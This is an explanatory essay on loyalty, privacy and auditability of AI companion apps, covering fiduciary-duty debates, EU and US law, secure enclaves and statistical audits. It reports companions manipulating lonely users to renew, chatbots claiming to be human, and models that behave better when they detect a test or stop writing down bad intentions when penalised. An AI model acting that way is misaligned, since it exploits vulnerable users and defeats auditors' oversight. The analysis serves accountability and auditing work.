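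Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. If shareholders profit when users stay online longer or give up more data, Khan and Pozen argue, directors can't be loyal to both. They add that Balkin's lighter duties would leave targeted advertising in place, and that calling such companies fiduciaries might make them look respectable and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

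Balkin answers in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law even when this costs shareholders money. They may not pollute a river to raise profits, and they could not break a statute that required loyalty to users. Andrew Tuch defended the proposal on similar grounds the same year. This seems a good answer to the point about shareholders, since investment firms also have shareholders and still owe duties to their clients.

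A legal duty of loyalty is a weaker answer to the point about the business model, because a company that earns more from attached users will still have reason to look for gaps in the law. Balkin replies that such duties would force companies to change how they make money, and that governments can also use competition law. How much companies would have to change depends on how strict the duty is.

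### A lonely user and a lapsing subscription

Suppose Ruth's £10 subscription ends on Friday. She has told her companion that she has nobody to talk to once her son is asleep, and the software has inferred that she is easiest to persuade then. No court has decided what loyalty would require of her provider, but several cases are fairly clear under Balkin's principle.

The provider could still ask her to pay, just as doctors charge their patients. It would not take advantage of anyone by telling every user the date, the price and what will happen to their conversations. But a duty of loyalty would forbid the companion to bring up payment at midnight, just after she has said how empty the house feels, or to use a line such as "I don't want to lose you" because she is lonely.

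A provider could be disloyal to Ruth without sending her any message. If its records show that lonely people rarely cancel, it could offer everyone else half price and charge Ruth the full amount. A duty of loyalty covers this because the provider uses what she confided to make her worse off. It would be hard to call this manipulation, since it doesn't change her beliefs or feelings.

The provider needs to take more care with the companion's memories of Ruth. She needs to know if it will delete them on Friday, but that is also her strongest reason to pay. A loyal provider would tell her plainly and either let her download them or keep them for a few months in case she came back.

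If Ruth asks the companion whether to renew, it should answer as it would if the provider had nothing to gain. It might tell her, for example, that she used it on only four evenings this month and the free version would do. The case is harder if the companion has evidence that she now talks to it instead of to her sister. A lawyer has to tell a client when a case isn't worth pursuing, and a companion under an equally strict duty should suggest that Ruth might be better off without it. Balkin's lighter duty probably wouldn't require this. Under the strict duty, the provider would lose some of its most dependable customers, which is the conflict Khan and Pozen had in mind.

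A provider could avoid the clearest breaches by keeping its sales system from accessing memories and inferences, and by stopping the companion from bringing up renewal on its own. Auditors could then check whether lonely users get the same offers at the same times of day as other people.

### What European law covers

The GDPR mainly regulates the collection and use of personal data, but it also covers inferences, because a company's guess about an identifiable person is personal data. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that data that reveals something sensitive only indirectly still gets the stronger protection for sensitive data. Loomba and Leong point out that the law's accuracy requirement and right to correction apply to what an AI memory stores. The GDPR covers influence less fully. People can stop a company from using their data for direct marketing, but no provision deals specifically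 with an AI companion that uses someone's fears to keep them talking.

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the risks of the app's influence on children and emotionally fragile people. But the authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 under rules about data collection, because the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using the data, an adequate privacy notice and working age checks.

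Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

A midnight plea might meet the first two conditions if Ruth renewed because of it. Losing £10 would hardly meet the third, although months of lost sleep and isolation might. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Whether loneliness counts as a social situation is unsettled.

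### What American law covers

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' legal protections depend largely on where they live. California's privacy act gives people rights over the data collected about them. Loomba and Leong note that the act expressly treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information.

California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, regulates how chatbots behave more than how companies handle data. Companies must tell users that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law doesn't restrict what a companion may remember about an adult or how it may use those memories to keep that person subscribed.

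Disclosure can be a weak protection because an app can display a notice on the screen and still let its character contradict it. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that in November 2026 she asked chatbots on several companion platforms whether they were human. Chatbots on Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid claimed to be human, and one on Nastia called itself "fully flesh and blood". Pi said it was an AI.

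New York's law, in force since November 2025, likewise requires a procedure for responding to suicidal users and regular reminders that the companion is not human. The law defines a companion partly by its remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, but sets no limits on that memory. From January 2027, Washington State's law will ban some manipulative ways of prolonging a user's emotional relationship with a chatbot, such as feigning distress when the user tries to leave, but the ban will protect only minors.

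Utah comes closest to a duty of loyalty, though only for mental health chatbots. Since 2025, the state has barred their suppliers, with some exceptions, from selling or sharing what users type, or using it to choose and tailor advertisements. One exception lets a supplier use that text when deciding whether to advertise the chatbot itself, which is what Ruth's provider would want to do.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how their companions make money from engagement, how they test for harm, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders collect information for a study and impose no new rules. The FTC can separately act against deceptive practices, which seem to include false promises of confidentiality. Phillips describes lawsuits by two states. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI alleges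 an "uncontrolled experiment" on residents, and California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, makes a similar allegation.

| | Collection | Inference | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, as personal data | Mainly direct marketing |
| Italy's fine against Replika | Yes | No | No, despite the original concern |
| EU ban on manipulative AI | No | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely |
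| California privacy act | Yes | Yes, when used for profiling | Some control over targeted advertising |
| California companion law | No | No | Disclosure, crisis procedures, breaks for minors |
| New York companion law | No | No | Reminders and crisis procedures |
| Washington companion law, from 2027 | No | No | Some tactics, for minors only |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | Sale and sharing | No separate rule | Advertising, with an exception |
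| FTC inquiry | Asks about it | Not a separate topic | Asks about it |
| Rulings on privilege | Only use as evidence | No | No |

### The case for rules on inference

Chesterman (2026) argues in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* that privacy law focuses too much on data collection. He wants regulators to ask whether a system inferred something sensitive, such as that a user is lonely, whether it needed to, and whether it used the inference to influence the user's behaviour.

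European and Californian law already give people some rights over inferences, so the gap is narrower than he suggests. But those rights work best when there is a record to inspect and correct. A language model can respond to Ruth's loneliness without anyone recording that she is lonely. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, assistants drew out private facts even when they didn't state their own assumptions.

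Asking whether an inference was necessary will not always help either. California's law requires companions to respond to suicidal thoughts, which often means inferring them from hints. A ban on sensitive inferences would make that harder and keep a companion from inferring that Ruth needs company and telling her about a parents' group.

Chesterman's question about behaviour is the most useful of the three because it distinguishes the parents' group from the midnight plea, even though both start from the same inference. To enforce a rule based on it, a regulator would have to compare how the companion treats lonely people with how it treats everyone else, because reading what the provider had stored wouldn't be enough.

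## What users and outside auditors can verify

A law against using Ruth's loneliness to sell her a subscription would help only if someone could find out when her provider broke it, and the same is true of the provider's promises. The provider might make a privacy claim (her messages go only where it says they go), a record claim (the memory page shows everything the companion has stored about her, accurately), and a loyalty claim (the companion uses what it knows in her interest).

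Each claim can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence. For example, *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta plans an option for its assistant Muse that would keep even the company from seeing a user's data, and that Meta expects to earn money from Muse by taking a small fee on transactions. Even if that option kept a user's data private, Meta could still have a financial reason for Muse to recommend purchases.

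### How a phone can check a distant server

Ordinary encryption protects Ruth's message on its way to the provider, but the model needs the unencrypted text to answer it, so the provider's server ends up with a readable copy. Cryptographic methods that compute on data while it stays encrypted can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature. But a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), a review that the security firm NCC Group carried out for Google.

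Confidential computing aims to hide a user's text from everyone and everything except the machine that must process it. The server's processor sets aside an area called a secure enclave, encrypts its memory, and blocks access by everything else on the server, including the operating system and the administrators' tools. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating who runs a chip from who secures it. In this case, the companion's provider runs the server, and a chip maker such as AMD provides the protection.

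When the enclave starts, the processor measures the software inside it by computing a hash, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing even one line of the software gives a different hash. The processor then signs the hash with a secret key that is unique to that chip. The result is a remote attestation, which in simplified form is:

attestation = Sign(chip's key; hash of the software, enclave's public key, random number from the phone)

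Ruth's phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, then looks for the hash in a public log of approved software. The provider can add entries to the log but can't remove or alter them, so it can't run a special version for Ruth without leaving a trace that researchers could find. The phone sends her message only if both checks pass, and encrypts it so that only this enclave can read it.

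Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide that the company updated in October 2026, explains that requests also pass through a relay run by another company. The relay can identify the sender but cannot read the request, which reaches Meta's gateway encrypted and without the sender's identity. Someone who had tampered with one server would therefore find it hard to route Ruth's messages to it.

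### How an attestation can be valid and the chat still exposed

An attestation identifies the software in the enclave but doesn't establish that the software is safe. It also covers only what the processor measured, which the security firm Trail of Bits found to be a problem when it examined WhatsApp's system before launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious.

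One flaw was that the system loaded some configuration files after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have used them to insert a program that copied every message to another server, and the attestation would still have been valid. Another flaw was that the attestation contained no random number from the phone. An attacker who broke into a single enclave once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them indefinitely to run a fake server that every phone would trust. The system also accepted the security-patch level that a chip's firmware reported about itself, so old firmware with known holes could have passed as new.

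Meta fixed all the serious problems. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 completely and four partially, and it explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers a separate review of WhatsApp's message summaries, and heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings from NCC Group, for a total of 49. Meta paid for both reviews, but they are much better evidence than a privacy policy because the reviewers published flaws that embarrassed their client. Trail of Bits expects other companies' systems to contain similar flaws.

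Physical access is harder to guard against, since whoever owns the data centre can open the machines. Meta acknowledges in its guide that the Nvidia processors it uses don't encrypt their main memory or, when a model needs several processors, the links between them. To protect the links, Meta relies partly on their high speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. dkg argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that confidential computing is unreliable, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself.

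That criticism is fair if Ruth fears that the whole company is conspiring to read her chats. But most of her risks are more ordinary, such as a curious employee, an advertising team, a court order for old conversations, or the sale of stored chats if the provider goes bankrupt. An enclave that works as described and stores nothing protects her well against all of these.

### Four systems in use

Apple introduced *Private Cloud Compute* in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) highlighted the company's promise to publish every version of the software and to have its devices send data only to servers that can prove they run a published version. Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that, for components there that could leak data, this proof depends on hardware from at least two independent vendors,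 so compromising one vendor would not be enough to defeat it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

Anderson and colleagues spent 100 working days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute and concluded that a rogue administrator should not be able to get at users' data, but that Google as a whole could. At the time, phones relied on one of Google's internal systems to identify genuine servers. Google also designs and builds the AI chips. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based part of the platform.

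In September 2026, Google published a tamper-proof record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that devices will be able to verify the software before sending anything personal. Users should then have to take less on Google's word, although they still have to trust its chips.

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, runs a private chatbot called Confer. He says that only the user can read a conversation and that he can't (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). LLMBase's *Signal Creator Moxie Marlinspike Brings Encryption Technology to Meta AI* quotes the cryptographer JP Aumasson, who calls Confer "probably the best private AI solution, all things considered", but notes gaps in its published documentation.

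| | What outsiders can examine | Outside assessment | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | All server software, and live machines set aside for research | Researchers can earn bounties for finding flaws | On its own servers, Apple makes the chips as well as running them |
| Meta's Private Processing | A log of approved software, which Cloudflare keeps | Trail of Bits and NCC Group | Physical attacks, and difficulty rebuilding the software from source to check it |
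| Google's Private AI Compute | A public record of server software | NCC Group in 2025, and an audit published in 2026 | Google makes the AI chips |
| Confer | Incomplete documentation | One cryptographer's favourable opinion | Users depend more on Marlinspike's word |

Most people who confide in a chatbot use none of these. Marlinspike says that ChatGPT and Claude "are not operating private services", though he thinks the large companies could build one. Anthropic has published a research design in which sensitive data would stay encrypted except while it is being processed. Muse's default setting lets Meta train its models on conversations, so a user who wants privacy still has to look for the right option.

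### Privacy at the cost of memory

Incognito Chat, which Meta announced in May 2026 for WhatsApp and its Meta AI app, is the protected mode closest to an AI companion. In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) call it the first mass-market version of the Sealed Mode that Christakis had proposed two months earlier. Incognito Chat sends web searches without the user's identity, and users can turn searching off.

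Incognito Chat keeps no memory of a conversation once the user leaves it. It could comfort Ruth on any one night without ever learning about her mother, and it could not detect that she had asked the same question five nights in a row. Christakis's proposal allowed such memories, but Meta chose not to include them.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a system in which Google would keep each user's memories in an encrypted database and store the keys only on that user's devices. When the model needed a memory, a secure enclave would decrypt it briefly, answer, save anything new and encrypt it again. Google describes the uses of this memory as possibilities, so nobody can rely on it for a companion yet.

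### Keeping the companion on one's own device

A companion that runs entirely on Ruth's laptop avoids most of the questions about servers. dkg considers this the minimum for anyone who wants AI in private conversations. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also find local processing less concerning than processing on a company's servers, in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

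Ruth can test part of the privacy claim herself by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether the companion still answers. If it does, the model runs on her machine. The app could still send her chats once she reconnected, but she could use a firewall to keep the app offline permanently.

A local companion also changes only when she installs a new version. If anyone can download its model, researchers can test exactly the same file as often as they like without the developer knowing. The record claim is easier to check too, because the memories are in files on her disk, although she may need help to find and read them.

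The main disadvantage of running a companion locally is that models small enough for a laptop or phone are weaker than the largest ones. Apple still sends its most demanding requests to servers. Storing chats locally also changes who is likely to read them. For someone with a controlling partner, a record of her fears on a shared laptop may be more dangerous than a copy in a data centre. A local model can also flatter her as readily as a remote one, so running it locally gives no more evidence that it is loyal to her.

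### Whether the memory page is complete

A memory page helps Ruth check whether the notes about her are true, which she can judge better than anyone. It helps her less in checking whether the notes are complete, because a missing note is hard for her to notice.

Links to evidence make mistakes easier to catch. If a note records that Ruth feels unsafe at home, a link might show her that it came from a message about a broken lock, and she could correct it at once. Links beneath a reply can also show her which notes the model received, but not which ones affected the answer. Because replies vary by chance, she would have to ask the same question several times with a note and several times without it to find out whether it made a difference.

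In Europe, a user can ask for a copy of her data, as participants in the ChatGPT data-donation study did, and may find records that the app doesn't display. But the company prepares the copy, and she can't tell whether it left anything out. Some of the copy may also be unreadable, because memory software often stores text as long lists of numbers so that it can search by meaning.

Even a complete, accurate copy of the stored record would omit conclusions that the model draws afresh each time, such as that Ruth is lonely tonight. She would have no way to learn what the companion had inferred.

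Outsiders can test whether an assistant's memory page is complete by planting facts, as Jarin and colleagues did with their invented users. If the assistant reveals a planted fact that the page doesn't show, the page is incomplete. But the assistant may also have kept a planted fact without mentioning it.

Enclaves could eventually allow a firmer answer. If the published software could save memories only to one database, and Ruth's phone could display everything in it, experts could confirm from the code that no other store existed. Google's planned design, with a separate database for each user, would suit this check.

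### What 300 clean tests establish

To check the loyalty claim, auditors have to observe how the companion behaves. They can write to it as people like Ruth would and count the manipulative replies. Suppose an auditor runs 300 independent tests and finds none. If the true rate of manipulation is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is therefore where

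(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could be zero, but it could also be as high as about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximation of this upper limit. At a 1% rate, if Ruth receives 30 replies a night, about nine a month would be manipulative.

| Independent tests, all clean | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Manipulative messages per 10,000 at that rate |
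|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 1,800 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, the wellness app Flourish sent no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. By the same calculation, its rate of manipulative replies could still be as high as 1.5%.

The tests have to be independent, and replies from the same conversation usually aren't. If the 300 replies came from 30 conversations, each either manipulative throughout or clean throughout, the auditor has only 30 independent tests and a limit of 9.5%.

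An average can also hide the fact that a companion treats some people worse than others. If only 15 of the 300 test messages came from lonely parents writing late at night, the clean result is still consistent with a manipulation rate of 18% for people like Ruth. The auditor also needs a reliable way to recognise manipulation. If the grader, whether a person or another model, misses a fifth of manipulative replies, the upper limit on the overall rate rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

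To test whether a companion exploits loneliness, auditors would compare how it treats lonely users and others. Suppose it pressed 4% of lonely users to renew and 2% of everyone else. Auditors would need about 1,140 independent conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A regulator or a university could run that many with simulated users. Ruth has only her own conversations. She can ask for advice with and without her history and compare the answers, but that would give her a hint at best.

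### When tests differ from real use

More tests reduce uncertainty due to chance, but they don't help if the test conversations are unlike real ones. The audit of goodbyes, for example, used only very short conversations. An auditor could have a model write a year of history for an invented user, but that life would probably be tidier than Ruth's. Histories donated by real people would be more realistic. Even then, the auditor could test only the companion's next reply, not how the person would have responded over the following month.

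Some harms, such as drifting away from friends, may take months to appear. The best way to detect them would be to switch off a feature for a random group of long-term users and compare their lives with those of users who still have it. Providers can do this far more easily than outsiders, who would need a provider's cooperation or a large budget.

Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, perhaps because the user's problem is too neat or resembles a published example. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass 30,000 tests and still manipulate Ruth. Auditors can reduce this risk by basing scenarios on real conversations.

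Keeping the scenarios secret also helps prevent a developer from training its model to pass. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a trial in which cryptography protected both the confidential test questions and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Outsiders could use such a method to run private tests without either side handing over its secrets. The method would not stop a model from noticing that a question looks like a test.

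### Looking at a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a companion wrote that mentioning Ruth's mother would keep her talking, that would be strong evidence against the loyalty claim. Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence for the claim, because a model may leave out something that influenced its answer, and recent models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. A warm message at bedtime takes little reasoning anyway. Developers can make this worse by penalising bad intentions in the written reasoning, since the model may learn to stop writing them down while behaving as before.

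Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity instead of its text. They can check, for example, whether patterns that accompany flattery are stronger when the user seems lonely. This could help auditors choose which conversations to read first. But researchers mainly find the patterns they know to look for, and they cannot yet identify a model's aims reliably enough to certify a companion as loyal. They also need the model's weights, which the leading companies mostly keep private.

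### Private chats hide manipulation too

Stronger privacy can make the loyalty claim harder to check. An ordinary provider can search real conversations for manipulative replies, and a regulator can demand to see some of those conversations. Neither can do this with Incognito Chat. Christakis and Swire point out that Meta's own product writes messages that Meta can't inspect, whereas in ordinary encrypted messaging the company only carries messages that people write to each other.

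Meta runs safety software inside the enclave that can block a harmful reply, but the software's decisions stay there too. Users can report a conversation, which sends it to Meta for review. But Ruth would report one only if she noticed something wrong, and in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, the line that was most effective at keeping people talking barely bothered them.

Marlinspike wants companies to monitor their models rather than their users. He proposes that they train narrow models, each able to detect one kind of bad behaviour, and use these to check the general ones. This suits companions well, because testers wouldn't need to read anyone's chats to catch one that pressures lonely people, but the tests would have to resemble real use. An enclave could also count suspected manipulation in real conversations and release only a total for thousands of users, though the count's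 accuracy would depend on the detection software.

The public logs built for privacy could also make behavioural tests more useful. Meta's log covers model weights as well as ordinary software, and NCC Group reports that it includes hashes of the instructions given to the model. An auditor could therefore test one exact version of a companion and publish its hash, and Ruth's phone could connect only to that version. The provider could then not replace the audited companion with an untested one.

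### Who can check each claim now

As of December 2026, outsiders can check the privacy claim more rigorously than the others, but only for services built to allow it. Ruth's phone can check it automatically, provided that specialists have examined the software and the chips work as their makers say. She can correct the notes she can see. Researchers can catch a memory page that leaves things out, but only the provider, or a regulator with access to its systems, could establish that the page is complete.

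Outside researchers can also detect a companion that often manipulates people, as the audit of goodbyes did. Nobody can yet show that a companion serves a particular user's interests over several years. The provider has the most evidence, unless it has blocked its own access to the conversations, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer.
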